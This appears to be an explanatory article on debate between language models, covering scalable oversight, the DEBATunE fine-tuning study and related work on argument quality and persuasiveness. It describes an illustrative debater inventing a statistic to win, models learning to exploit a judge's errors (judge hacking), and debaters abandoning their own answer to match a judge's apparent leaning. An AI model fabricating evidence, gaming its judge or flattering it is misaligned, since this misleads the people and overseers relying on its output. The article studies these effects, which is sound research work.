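# Adversarial debate between language models: its effect on argument quality and its use as training data

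## How a debate between two models works and what can be learned from it

A large language model is a program that writes text in response to a prompt, and the same model can argue either side of almost any question. In a debate, an experimenter has two models, or two copies of one, argue opposite sides over several rounds. In most versions, a judge (a person or another model) then reads the transcript and decides which side was right. Researchers use debates to get better arguments or answers from the models immediately, or to produce training data, on the theory that whatever holds up against an opponent is worth learning from.

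Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth* traces judged debate to 2018, when Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed training AI by debate. The method was a response to a worry about supervision. People correct today's models by rating their output, but this stops working once the output is too difficult for the rater. Debate is one form of scalable oversight, the name for methods that let a weaker supervisor correctly judge a stronger model's work. The hope is that each debater will point out the other's mistakes, and that a judge can confirm a mistake more easily than find it.

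### A debate on organ donation

Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a model on statements written through debate. Their paper, *Can LLMs Speak For Diverse People?*, uses the motion "Organ donation should be mandatory" as an example. An invented debate on the same motion shows the usual steps.

The experimenter first writes a stance prompt for each model. Model A receives the motion with instructions to support it, answer the opponent's points and never change sides. Model B receives the same instructions with "oppose" in place of "support".

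Model A argues that organ donation after death should be compulsory. It says that people on waiting lists die for lack of organs that families bury or cremate every day, that the dead no longer need them, and that many states already let a coroner order an autopsy against a family's wishes. Model B replies that the state does not own a person's body after death and that some believers must bury it whole. B also claims that when one country made donation compulsory, hospital admissions fell by half because patients no longer trusted their doctors, but it has invented both the country and the figure.

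In the rebuttals, A partly concedes on religion and offers an exemption for conscientious objectors. B argues that a duty with an exemption is not mandatory, so A has abandoned the motion. A answers that conscription was still conscription in countries that excused pacifists, and neither model returns to the hospital figure.

Each model then writes a closing statement after reading the whole exchange. A's closing claims less than its opening and is better defended, because it answers the objection about exemptions before a reader can raise it. The judge, a third model, gives the win to B because A did not respond to B's strongest evidence.

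### Choices in the set-up

A and B were assigned their stances. When a question has a right answer, this forces one model to defend a wrong one, so some experimenters let a debater choose. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, ran both versions at Google DeepMind. In their open debate, one debater argues for the answer it would have given unprompted, and the opponent argues for the other answer. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, loosen the format further. A proposer writes its own solution to a problem and a critic agrees or disagrees with it, so the two can end up on the same side. The judge rules only on whether the solution is correct.

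A and B spoke in sequence, which gives one of them the last word, and Kenton told Quanta Magazine that even this can affect how models behave. *Evaluating the Performance of Large Language Models via Debates* (Moniri, Hassani and Dobriban, 2024) also uses sequential turns, but it runs every topic twice, with the roles reversed the second time, and credits a model with a topic only if it wins both times. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) had both debaters write each round simultaneously, seeing only the earlier rounds. It also limited each speech to 150 words and the whole transcript to 900, because model judges tend to favour longer text. In one variant, the judge could question the debaters between rounds.

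A larger difference is what the experimenter wants from the disagreement. In an adversarial debate, the experimenter has two models defend incompatible positions to the end. In a consensus debate, several models answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own, and the experimenter then takes a shared answer, usually by majority vote. Papers call both "debate", but a finding about one may not hold for the other. A consensus debate doesn't need a judge, and neither does an adversarial debate if the experimenter wants only the text.

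How much a debate helps a judge depends largely on what the judge can see. In a hidden-text setting, the debaters have read a source, such as a short story, that the judge has not, so they can provide new facts. A judge who sees everything can gain only help with thinking. Debaters face a related limit. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026) proves in *PACE* that if they all start from the same material, exchanging messages cannot add information about the answer beyond what that material already contains. Debate may still help, since no model extracts everything from its prompt in one reading. But it is then one of several ways to use computation, so it matters a great deal what debate is compared with.

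### What a debate leaves behind for training

A developer who wants to train on debates can keep four different things, and each rests on a different act of trust.

| What the developer keeps | In the organ donation debate | Use in training | What the developer has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final statement | A's closing statement | A response for the model to imitate | That the debate improved the text |
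| Transcript | Every speech by A and B | Examples of how to attack, answer and concede | That the moves are worth copying |
| Agreed answer | None, since A and B never agree | A label in place of a known correct answer | That agreement is a sign of truth |
| Verdict | "B wins" | A reward for B and a penalty for A | That the judge was right |

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) is a book-length introduction to the main training methods. The simplest is supervised fine-tuning, in which a model is trained to reproduce example responses. One example could pair a request to argue for mandatory donation with A's closing statement. The model learns whatever the examples contain, so if they included B's closing statement, it would learn the hospital figure too.

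Preference optimisation trains a model on pairs of responses to the same request, one better and one worse. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a common form that needs no separate model to score the responses. It makes the better response more probable relative to the worse one, and measures both changes from the model's starting point to limit how far the model drifts. In a pair drawn from a debate, the better and worse responses might be A's closing statement and A's opening, or the winner's speech and the loser's.

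In reinforcement learning, the model writes something new, receives a score and becomes more likely to write what scored well. When an AI judge gives the score, the method works even on questions that have no answer key, such as those about organ donation. However, the model can learn to exploit the judge's errors instead of being right, which is known as judge hacking. When answers are checkable, no judge is needed because a program can confirm that a sum is correct or that code passes its tests. Training on debate verdicts is an attempt to get a dependable score where no such program exists. Elasky and colleagues point out that approving a wrong solution does more damage than rejecting a right one, because approval reinforces bad reasoning while rejection only withholds a reward.

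Self-play is reinforcement learning in which copies of one model take both sides and learn from who wins. *SPIRAL* (2025) applies it to two-player games in which one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. The opponent improves as fast as the learner, so the game never becomes easy, but the constant change can also make training unstable. *SPIRAL* therefore compares each result with what a player in that role normally scores. Without this comparison, an advantage that came from the role could be mistaken for skill. In a debate on mandatory donation, for example, the model arguing against it might win only because its case was easier to make.

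In best-of-N, the experimenter draws N outputs and keeps the one that a scoring model rates highest. This requires no training and uses little compute, and it gives a preview of what training towards that score might produce. Khan and colleagues used it with N = 16 to make their debaters more persuasive.

### What to compare a debate with

Model A's closing statement was better than its opening, but this isn't evidence that debate improved it, because A also had more turns to write and more text to read. A single model given as many turns and as much text might have done as well.

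Debate is often compared with a single answer from one model, which is the easiest baseline to beat. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reviewed nine published studies of multi-agent systems, including debate, and found 123 comparisons in which the system beat a single answer and the study also reported a stronger baseline, in which one model draws several answers. In 53 of the 123, the system's advantage disappeared against the stronger baseline. One of the nine studies, by Choi and colleagues (2025), provides an example. Averaged over 14 pairings of model and test, a single run scored 67.0 percent, a debate among five agents scored 71.5 percent, and a simple majority vote over the answers those agents gave before the debate scored 74.7 percent.

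Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives a formula for the number of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, used in a debate. If K debaters speak for T rounds and each reads what the others wrote in the previous round, the debate uses as many tokens as KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r separate answers, where r is the answer's share of the tokens in one prompt and answer together. With two debaters, three rounds and answers as long as the prompt (r = ½), the debate uses as many tokens as eight separate answers, or twelve if the debaters reread the entire record every round.

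Essays can't be combined by majority vote, so the natural baseline for a debate that produces argued prose is one model revising its own draft with equal computation. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, included a self-revision control in their study of consensus debates among ten copies of a small model, on hard mathematics and university-level test questions. In the control, each copy received the same instruction to revise and its own previous answer, but not the other copies' answers. Another condition gave the copies reasoning about unrelated problems, to test whether extra text alone made a difference. Debate used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens as self-revision and was never more accurate.

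In other experiments, voting mostly did at least as well as debate, but the results on revision were more mixed. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026), which reports on 23 models, three agents debating for three rounds beat one agent by 3.3 to 6.6 percentage points on three of four tasks, but a vote over nine independent answers did at least as well as debate on all four. *Think More or Read More?* (2026) also finds voting at least as good as debate. However, debate did better than a single model reasoning at greater length when both generated the same number of tokens, contrary to an earlier result by Tran and Kiela. *RedDebate* (2025) measured safety instead of correctness, and found that a model criticising its own responses made more errors than three turns of debate on nearly the same token budget. Most of this evidence concerns questions with short correct answers, so it is weak evidence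 of how opposition affects an essay.

The simplest baseline for a judged debate is the judge answering alone, but the usual one is consultancy, in which one model argues to the judge with no opponent. Experimenters commonly assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time. Judges do worse with this kind of consultancy than with debate, and *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes one reason from the human experiments, which is that many errors arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. Kenton and colleagues also found that debate beat consultancy, but they concede that a consultant who is wrong half the time is probably a weak baseline. In open consultancy, the consultant chooses which answer to defend, so it is never forced to argue for a wrong one. In double consultancy, the judge hears a case for each answer from consultants who never reply to each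 other. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that double consultancy was the strongest baseline in the study that introduced it. If a debate only matches double consultancy, its benefit comes from the judge hearing both sides, and the rebuttals have added nothing.

### Quality, persuasiveness, salience and accuracy

Even a debate that beats every rival has to be better at something in particular, and studies measure at least four things.

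*Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026) describes how theorists of argument divide quality into cogency, reasonableness and effectiveness. An argument is cogent if its premises are acceptable, relevant and sufficient for the conclusion. It is reasonable if it helps to settle the disagreement, which includes answering objections. It is effective if it persuades its audience. Since effectiveness is the same as persuasiveness, it is clearer to use "quality" only for cogency and reasonableness.

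Persuasiveness depends on how readers respond to an argument. Khan and colleagues measure it as the rate at which a judge picks a debater's answer, which can be computed without knowing which answer is correct.

Salience, meaning whether a text gives its space to the points that matter most, is harder to assess because researchers disagree about how to identify those points. Bar-Haim, Kantor and colleagues (2020), in *Quantitative Argument Summarization and Beyond*, count how many arguments in a collection make a given point. *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025) instead examines what a model keeps when it has to shorten a summary, down to as few as ten words. The two methods can give different results. Models gave adverse effects a steady place in summaries of clinical trials, for example, though only 26 percent of the abstracts mentioned any. The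 models' priorities also matched those of human experts only weakly, so anyone calling a text "salient" needs to specify for whom. Li and colleagues describe their debate-written statements as more salient, but they scored general response quality and stance controllability, which is how reliably a text supports the side its author was assigned.

Accuracy is agreement with the facts. The organ donation motion has no correct answer, although individual claims about it can be true or false. When a question has a correct answer, judge accuracy is how often the judge's verdict is right, and proposer accuracy is how often the proposer's answer is right. A judge may get better at catching wrong solutions while the proposer still produces just as many.

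B's hospital figure shows that an argument can do well on some measures and badly on others. It was persuasive enough to win the debate, and it was salient because a policy that frightens patients away from hospitals may cause more deaths than it prevents. But it was wholly inaccurate. Its quality was mixed. It was relevant to the conclusion, but a careful reader had no reason to accept its premise, because B named no country and gave no source. A's reply about conscription was accurate and answered the objection directly, but the judge disregarded it.

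*Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2026) found a similar split in 192 debates on British politics between 13 students and nine set-ups of three language models. Readers who compared excerpts for persuasiveness ranked all nine model set-ups above every student. A second ranking used formal rules, under which a debater loses by conceding or withdrawing its opening claim. In that ranking, a student came first, the readers' favourite came thirteenth, and the student whom readers had ranked last came tenth. The formal ranking is imprecise because each model judged whether it had conceded, which rewards refusing to concede. The debates also covered only one topic and used models that are now old, and the study includes no significance tests.

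The effect of persuasiveness on judges' accuracy may depend on whether an opponent can reply. When Khan and colleagues made lone consultants more persuasive, judges reached the right answer less often, but when they made the debaters on both sides more persuasive, judges reached it more often.

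## Fine-tuning on statements written through debate: the DEBATunE experiment

DEBATunE, the 2024 experiment that the organ donation motion comes from, is the most direct test of text written through debate as training data. Li and colleagues had two copies of GPT-3.5 debate several hundred controversial topics, kept the closing statements, and fine-tuned smaller models to write such statements without debating first.

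Li and colleagues wanted stance controllability, meaning that a model argues for the side the user chooses. When a user with religious objections asked Vicuna 7B, a small open-weight chat model, for a case against mandatory donation, it argued that the user should donate. Li and colleagues attribute this to training that pulls models towards opinions most people would accept, which leaves people with minority views without help in arguing for them. They also rejected consensus debate, because the need to agree limits how far either debater can develop its side.

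### From a topic to a training example

About 200 of the topics came from existing debate datasets, and the researchers gathered about a thousand more on ethics, technology, economics and other fields. They removed near-duplicates by hand and reworded the rest so that each had clear sides for and against. This left 710 topics, 630 for training and 80 for testing. GPT-3.5 wrote five seed arguments for each side of each topic, each a single sentence giving one reason. For example, one seed argument on whether AI ethics needs more regulation is that AI systems should put human well-being and safety first.

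Each debate starts from one seed argument, which Agent 1 defends and Agent 2 attacks. If t is the topic, p the side that Agent 1 supports and a the seed argument, the first round is

A₁ ~ M(· | t, p, a)

B₁ ~ M(· | t, p, a, A₁)

Here A₁ and B₁ are the two speeches, M is the debating model, "~" means "is a sample from", and everything after the bar is text in the model's prompt. Agent 2 has instructions to look for a logical flaw in A₁, raise questions and offer contrary evidence. Agent 1 must then answer the questions and improve its statement. After m such rounds, Agent 1 reads the whole exchange and writes a closing statement, S:

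S ~ M(· | t, p, a, A₁, B₁, …, Aₘ, Bₘ)

Only Agent 1 writes the final statement, S. Agent 2's speeches influence S but never become training examples. Statements against a topic come from debates in which Agent 1 defends a seed argument against it. By default, a debate has two rounds and each side of a topic has three seed arguments. With 630 topics and two sides per topic, this produces 630 × 2 × 3 = 3,780 training statements.

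Fine-tuning then searches for the model parameters θ that maximise

Σₜ Σᵢ [ log P(S⁺ₜᵢ | t, for, a⁺ₜᵢ; θ) + log P(S⁻ₜᵢ | t, against, a⁻ₜᵢ; θ) ]

The plus and minus signs mark the two sides, and i indexes the seed arguments. Training maximizes the probability of each closing statement given a request that names the topic, the side and the seed.

GPT-3.5 wrote the closing statement S with an opponent's attacks in its context, but the fine-tuned model has to produce S from the request alone. It never sees the debate during training, so it can learn from the debate only what shows in S. In *Latent Agents*, Yi, Mueller and Lee instead train a single model on the structure of a whole debate and then shorten what it writes.

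### Scoring quality and stance

For response quality, GPT-4 read two models' responses to the same request and rated each from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail together. It rated every pair in both orders, because model judges can favour a response for its position. There were 160 comparisons, and a model's score is

(wins − losses) / 160 + 1

A score of 1 means the model did as well as the comparison model, 2 means it won every time, and 0 means it lost every time.

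Controllability is the share of responses marked good, averaged over requests to support a topic and requests to oppose one. The test set had 240 of each. GPT-4 read each topic and response without knowing the assigned side, then estimated what percentage of the text supported the topic and what percentage opposed it. Li and colleagues used these estimates to mark each response good or bad. Ideally, GPT-4 would put the whole text on the assigned side.

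A model can write poor arguments and still keep to its assigned side, which is what controllability measures. Alpaca 7B lost 157 of its 160 quality comparisons with the main DEBATunE model, yet it had the highest controllability of the nine outside models in the study, at 0.910. LLaMA2 Chat 13B scored only 0.327 on controllability.

### What the debate added

To isolate the effect of debate, the researchers also trained a model on statements that GPT-3.5 wrote on the same topics without an opponent. The quality scores below all come from comparisons with Vicuna 7B.

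| Training data | Quality | Controllability, supporting | Controllability, opposing | Controllability, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B as released | 1.00 | 0.900 | 0.796 | 0.848 |
| Statements written without debate | 1.64 | 0.946 | 0.813 | 0.879 |
| One round of debate | 1.79 | 0.954 | 0.950 | 0.952 |
| Two rounds | 1.81 | 0.958 | 0.979 | 0.969 |
| Three rounds | 1.79 | 0.967 | 0.963 | 0.965 |

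About four-fifths of the improvement in quality came from training on GPT-3.5's prose about controversial topics. Fine-tuning on statements written without an opponent raised the score from 1.00 to 1.64, and two rounds of debate added another 0.17. Debate accounted for most of the gain in controllability, which rose by 0.031 with the undebated statements and by a further 0.090 with debate.

Almost all of that 0.090 comes from requests to oppose a topic. The rates convert to 45 failures in 240 such requests for the model trained on undebated statements and 5 for the model trained on two-round debates. On requests to support, failures fell only from 13 to 10. DEBATunE therefore mostly taught a model that could already argue for a proposition to argue against one about as reliably.

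Li and colleagues attribute this effect to the opponent, which rebukes an agent that strays from its side. An agent that has had to answer objections will also deal with them in advance in its closing statement, and the fine-tuned model can copy this habit. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment leaves at least two simpler ones open.

Part of the gain may come from the system prompt, which tells both agents that they are in a debate and must keep to their assigned side. If the prompt for the undebated statements lacked this instruction, an experimenter could have obtained that part of the gain by adding one sentence to that prompt, without generating four extra speeches.

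The other is that GPT-3.5 wrote poor training examples without debate. In *Stance Drift*, Liu, Bien and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 112 debate propositions and a position on a five-point scale from "agree strongly" to "disagree strongly". Each model wrote a short argument for the position, and a fresh copy of the same model then read the argument and picked the position it expressed. With GPT-3.5-turbo, the reader picked the assigned position 62 percent of the time when it was strong agreement and 53 percent when it was strong disagreement. Across all five assigned positions, it placed 18 percent of the arguments on the opposite side. Some of these failures are reading errors, since GPT-3.5-turbo also did the reading. But if many of the statements it wrote without debate did argue for the wrong side, a model trained on them would have learned to do the same. Debate may then have helped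 by reducing the number of such statements, which a developer could also do by having GPT-4 discard every statement on the wrong side. DEBATunE does not include that comparison.

Beyond the first round, the differences are too small to interpret. A second round prevented 8 failures in 480, and a third added 2. Training on five seed arguments per side instead of three, with the same two-round debates, lowered controllability from 0.969 to 0.933. More examples of the same kind have no obvious reason to hurt, so chance probably moves the score by a few hundredths between training runs. The gap between debate and no debate is larger than that, since even the worst result from debate-written statements, 0.933, is well above the 0.879 without debate.

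The evidence on quality is weaker than it looks because the researchers compared the debate-trained model and the model trained on undebated statements only with Vicuna 7B, never with each other. The model trained on undebated statements already won 118 of its 160 comparisons and lost 15, which left little room for a better model to show an advantage.

### Results on general benchmarks

Li and colleagues also report that fine-tuning on statements written through debate makes a model better at following instructions in general. They fine-tuned two open models, Vicuna 7B and WizardLM 7B, only on these statements. With three seeds per side, their settings work out to only about 90 updates to each model.

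| Benchmark | Vicuna 7B | One seed per side | Three seeds per side | WizardLM 7B | One seed per side | Three seeds per side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparison with the original model | 1.00 | 1.22 | 1.26 | 1.00 | 1.37 | 1.34 |
| AlpacaEval (win rate, %) | 73.1 | 79.7 | 78.8 | 66.1 | 74.0 | 71.2 |
| MT-Bench (out of 10) | 6.07 | 5.90 | 6.13 | 5.56 | 5.57 | 5.70 |
| ARC (%) | 53.2 | 54.1 | 52.6 | 54.2 | 54.7 | 54.9 |
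| HellaSwag (%) | 77.4 | 77.2 | 76.5 | 79.3 | 78.6 | 78.1 |
| MMLU (%) | 50.8 | 51.2 | 51.1 | 46.9 | 47.0 | 46.9 |
| TruthfulQA (%) | 50.3 | 51.4 | 50.9 | 48.0 | 50.6 | 49.9 |

Some scores fell after fine-tuning, although the researchers describe the results as an improvement on all of their evaluations. Vicuna's score on MT-Bench, which tests conversation over several turns, fell with one seed per side. With three, its average over the last four tests in the table fell from 57.95 to 57.77. Scores on HellaSwag, in which a model picks the likeliest continuation of a passage, fell for all four fine-tuned models, and scores on MMLU, a large set of exam questions, hardly changed. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, rose for all four, by between 0.6 and 2.6 points.

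The large gains appear only in the pairwise comparison and AlpacaEval, where an AI judge chooses between two free-form responses. A fuller, more essay-like style would be expected to help there, whatever the model had learned about following instructions. Neither model had a counterpart trained on undebated statements, so these results can't show that debate caused even the real improvements.

### Are the statements better and more salient?

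The case for DEBATunE starts from the claim that debate produces "higher-quality and more salient statements". But GPT-4 graded the fine-tuned models' responses, not the statements used to train them, so the quality of the statements is only inferred from those responses. The models could also do well for other reasons, such as training on more uniform examples.

The researchers didn't measure salience, and their design leaves little of it to measure, because each request already contains a seed argument and the model doesn't have to decide which point matters most. If the seed is that compulsory donation violates religious freedom, the statement will be about religious freedom. A real test would involve asking the model for the case against mandatory donation without a seed, then counting how many people's arguments the statement covers, as Bar-Haim and colleagues do for summaries. What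 the researchers call salience seems closer to force and detail.

Some of the 0.17 that debate added to quality may come from longer statements, since the comparison didn't hold length equal. GPT-4 was instructed to treat "level of details" as a merit, and the scoring doesn't correct for model judges' usual preference for longer text. A closing statement could well be longer than a first answer because it draws on four earlier speeches. In *DS@GT at Touché*, Miyaguchi, Johnston and Potdar (2025) ran six leading models from three providers in structured debates and found that they argued well when they had relevant arguments to draw on but were verbose.

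A two-round debate also takes five calls to GPT-3.5 for each training example, compared with one for an undebated statement. Nobody tested the natural baseline of having GPT-3.5 revise its own statement four times. Some later work on debate verdicts controls for extra computation.

The nearest evidence on self-revision comes from Liu and colleagues, who told models to check a draft against the assigned position and revise it if the two didn't match. They also told the models that read the arguments to check their answers. This raised the share of positions preserved only slightly, from 57.0 to 58.6 percent with GPT-4o-mini and from 59.3 to 61.3 percent with GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 reached 77.5 percent only when the instruction took the viewpoint of an impartial reviewer and the model also reasoned at greater length. So self-revision by GPT-3.5 might not have kept statements on their assigned side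 as well as an opponent did. The comparison is loose because Liu and colleagues count a shift from "agree" to "agree strongly" as a failure, while DEBATunE counts it as a success.

GPT-4 is also a questionable judge of accuracy, because it had no sources to check against and gave a single score for accuracy and three other qualities combined. It could have mistaken an invented statistic, such as B's hospital figure, for useful detail. The safeguards that Li and colleagues propose, debaters with safety training and a filter on the output, are meant to catch toxic content rather than false claims.

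The controllability score has a different bias. The ideal response is one that GPT-4 places wholly on the assigned side, so a text may lose marks for stating the opposing case fairly before answering it. A careful judge would count the answered objection as support, but Liu and colleagues noticed in their models' arguments that models sometimes treated cautious support as opposition, and often reversed or misread propositions with words such as "ban".

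The study includes a check by human readers, but the way responses were sampled exaggerates the difference between the two models tested, DEBATunE-7B and Vicuna 7B. Failures were so rare that a random sample would have contained few of them, so for each model the researchers took every response that GPT-4 had marked bad and added randomly chosen good ones to make 100. Readers judged that 87 of DEBATunE-7B's responses kept to the assigned side, compared with 40 of Vicuna 7B's.

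These figures aren't success rates, because the two samples contained different shares of responses that GPT-4 had marked as bad. Judging by the controllability scores, GPT-4 had marked 15 of DEBATunE's 480 responses as bad and 73 of Vicuna's, so these responses made up 15 percent of one sample of 100 and 73 percent of the other. If the readers had agreed with GPT-4 about every response, they would have accepted 85 of DEBATunE's and 27 of Vicuna's. If they accepted every response that GPT-4 had marked as good, their verdicts correspond to success rates of about 97 percent for DEBATunE and 88 percent for Vicuna over the whole test set. DEBATunE's advantage is still real, but it is about 10 points instead of 47. The readers must also have accepted at least 13 of the 73 Vicuna responses that GPT-4 had marked as bad, so GPT-4 was probably somewhat too harsh on Vicuna.

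GPT-3.5 generated all the debates, and the models fine-tuned on the resulting statements were weaker than it. Li and colleagues name this as their main limitation because they don't know whether weaker models could debate well enough to produce useful statements. DEBATunE shows that a small model can learn a skill from a larger model's debates, but it provides no evidence that a model can improve by training on its own debates.

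### Replications and successors

Nobody appears to have replicated DEBATunE or run the controls it lacked. The closest successor, *InspireDebate* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), reused the 710 topics but changed what the model learns from at each stage.

GPT-4o first wrote arguments with step-by-step reasoning on 100 of the topics, without any debate. Small open models were then fine-tuned on these arguments, partly to stop them from refusing. Llama 3.1 8B, for instance, had declined to support the motion "We should abandon marriage". Each fine-tuned model then debated itself on another 510 topics, and an automatic scoring system, InspireScore, rated the debates. Higher-scoring and lower-scoring responses were paired for direct preference optimisation (DPO). The last 100 topics were used for testing.

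InspireScore averages six ratings. Four concern presentation: emotional appeal, clarity, arrangement and relevance. The other two are the share of factual claims that a web search supports and the share of conclusions that follow from their premises when a model translates the arguments into formal logic. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.393 before training. Training on the undebated examples raised its score to 0.598, and preference training on the self-debates raised it to 0.678. When the model could search the web during debates, the final score was 0.732.

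As in DEBATunE's result on quality, most of the gain came from text written without an opponent. Even the last 0.080 from training can't be credited to having an opponent, because Wang and colleagues didn't try preference training on arguments that the model wrote alone. They also used InspireScore to choose the training pairs and to grade the outcome, which favours any model that learned the score's quirks. Three human raters did confirm a large improvement, from 0.383 to 0.737 for the complete system, but their ratings don't show how much each stage contributed.

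Another of their experiments suggests that such training can easily make a model worse. They trained six models, choosing the preferred responses for each by a different one of the six ratings, and five scored below a model that had no preference training. Selecting for logical validity alone raised the average of the factual and logical ratings only from 0.643 to 0.655, while the average of the other four fell from 0.652 to 0.485. A developer who trains on debates has to decide what makes a speech good, and a narrow criterion can lower other qualities more than it raises the ones it targets.

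Wang and colleagues did not measure whether their models keep to an assigned side, so their work neither confirms nor undermines DEBATunE's main result. Other work since 2024 has moved further from DEBATunE. *SAD* (2026) takes preference pairs from debate trees, in which several replies branch from the same point in a discussion, and trains a debater to tell persuasive replies from mediocre ones. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Stimulate the Critical Thinking of LLMs via Debiasing Discussion*, also fine-tune a model on discussions between models with different stances, but they do so to stop it from giving in to users who disagree with it. A second stage of training rewards correctness, and the model improved at reading comprehension and logical reasoning. *Improving Neutral Point-of-View Generation with Data- and Parameter-Efficient RL* (2025) cites DEBATunE but has the opposite aim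 of making models write neutrally about controversial subjects.

Debates between models may not be the best source of one-sided text. Li and colleagues thought that statements written by people would be better, and suggested collecting them from debating websites. *DEBATE* (2025) gives this idea some support. It contains 36,383 messages that 2,832 people in the United States wrote in group discussions of 107 topics. Models that played the participants without further training moved toward agreement much more than the real groups did. Supervised fine-tuning and DPO on the human messages brought the models' stances closer to those of the people they were imitating. No one seems to have directly compared human-written statements with debate-written ones.

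Retrieval is another alternative. In *R-Debater* (Li and Li, 2025), a model looks up earlier arguments and evidence before it speaks. Twenty experienced debaters confirmed that it kept to its position and used evidence well.

The original problem has also shrunk, because a developer who wants a forceful case for either side can now usually just ask a model for it. In tests by Liu and colleagues, GPT-5.4 conveyed strong agreement 99.6 percent of the time and strong disagreement 98.2 percent of the time, without being trained on debates for this purpose.

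GPT-5.4 fails on moderate positions. It preserved mild agreement 14.7 percent of the time and mild disagreement 13.6 percent, mostly because the position came out as strong instead. GPT-5.4's reading of the arguments accounts for some of these failures. On the proposition that the use of AI should be abandoned, nine human readers took GPT-5.4's mildly opposed arguments as mild, while GPT-5.4 itself read them as strong. DEBATunE would be poorly suited to correcting the exaggeration, and training of this kind could make it worse, since the method allows only two positions and favours text that sits entirely on one side.

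Reversals haven't disappeared either. Liu and colleagues told GPT-5.4 to agree with the same proposition, though not strongly. Most of the readers classed all 20 of its arguments as disagreeing.

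## What opposition does to the quality, persuasiveness and variety of arguments

GPT-5.4 can argue forcefully for either side of a question, but it may argue better for one. When both models in a debate would give the same answer, assigning them opposite stances forces one to argue against its own answer. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) tested how this affects arguments about moral dilemmas and other subjective questions.

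### Arguing against a model's own answer

The researchers started with 300 questions, such as whether a personal trainer should exaggerate their certifications to a client. Four models (o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) answered each question five times in up to 50 words, and the researchers took each model's most common answer as its prior belief. They then reworded the questions and dropped every question on which at least one model changed its answer, leaving 145. A "belief" in this study is an answer that a model gives consistently.

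The four models debated each other on all 145 questions. Each debater gave three speeches of about 200 words, and a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, decided which side was right. In the simultaneous debates, every model defended both sides, and the judge read each debate twice, once with each side first.

To measure persuasiveness, Carro and colleagues gave each model an Elo rating, as in chess. If two debaters have ratings E₁ and E₂, the chance that the first one wins is

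1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400))

so a lead of 100 points means winning about 64 percent of the time. In the simultaneous debates, o3 came first with 110.7 and Gemini 2.0 Flash last with −88.3. The researchers then gave each model one rating for defending its belief and another for opposing it, and all four rated higher when they defended it. Lone consultants also won more often when they argued for what they believed.

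Because a verdict can depend on more than the argument, the researchers tested quality separately. GPT-5-chat compared two arguments that the same model had written on the same question, one for its belief and one against, without being told which was which. It chose between them on relevance (how much an argument adds to an understanding of the topic), clarity and use of evidence. There were three pairs for each question and model, 1,740 in total. On all three criteria, GPT-5-chat more often preferred the argument against the model's belief, even though the models won more often when arguing for their beliefs.

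Carro and colleagues suggest an analogy with lying. Lying takes effort, and people who lie often tell longer, more elaborate stories, so a reader may mistake the elaboration for quality. The researchers acknowledge that this may not apply to language models.

A simpler explanation is that one side of these questions is usually more popular. On the trainer's dilemma, the models put honesty first, so when two of them debate it, one has to defend exaggeration. If Haiku also prefers honesty, the debater arguing for what it believes will tend to win regardless of what either one writes. Haiku picked the same side of a question in 84.5 percent of its verdicts on simultaneous debates, regardless of which debater defended it, and Carro and colleagues think its own beliefs played a substantial part. The quality result may have a similar cause. The case for honesty is obvious, while a case for exaggeration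 needs reasons and examples, which GPT-5-chat could count as evidence. A fairer test would have two models that disagree on a question defend the same side of it. If belief matters, the model that believes in that side should still do better.

The instructions may also have made a difference. In the sequential debates and the consultancies, they told the model that the judge leaned against its belief. A model that put duty before revenge, for example, had to persuade a vindictive judge who favored vigilante justice. Haiku had actually been told to be objective. So a model defending its belief was writing for a hostile reader, which may have made its arguments seem less clear and relevant to a neutral one.

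The description of the judge also changed which side the models chose. They often abandoned their own answer for the one the judge seemed to favour, but rarely did so when they knew nothing about the judge. Debaters who are allowed to choose their side, as in Kenton and colleagues' study, may therefore not argue for the answer they would otherwise give.

Carro and colleagues acknowledge that they used no human judges and that their measure of belief is weak. GPT-5-chat preferred arguments against the arguing model's belief in consultancy as well as in debate, so the preference doesn't depend on having an opponent. The result is mildly reassuring for developers collecting one-sided text, since a model's arguments for a side it would reject seem no worse than its arguments for the other side.

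### The advantage of speaking second

In a sequential debate, the second speaker reads the first speaker's argument before replying and has the last word. Carro and colleagues ran 290 sequential debates for each pair of models and had each model open some of them. If speaking order made no difference, the second speaker would win about 145 debates, and would win more than 162 only about one time in fifty. In five of the six pairings, the second speaker won significantly more than half. The exception was o3 against Gemini 2.0 Flash, the most unequal pair. If the stronger model wins from either position, the first and second speakers each win about half the debates.

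In some consensus debates, the first speaker has the advantage instead. In *When Order Matters* (2026), a strong model and two weaker ones debated and settled on a majority answer. When the strong model spoke first rather than last, it had more influence and the final answers were more accurate.

A developer who rewards the winners of sequential debates therefore risks rewarding models for their place in the speaking order. Running every debate in both orders, or having both models write at the same time, would reduce this risk.

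### Quality and variety when models share drafts

A training set needs varied arguments as well as good ones, because a model trained on a thousand versions of one argument learns only that argument. In *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) measured both quality and variety on four tasks: argumentative writing, scientific ideas, practical problem-solving and general creative writing.

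Five copies of a small open model each wrote a response, then twice read the others' responses and revised their own. The same model then picked one response as the final output. The researchers didn't assign opposite stances, and in the standard version all copies had identical instructions. This was a consensus debate, so it can show the effect of sharing drafts but not of opposition.

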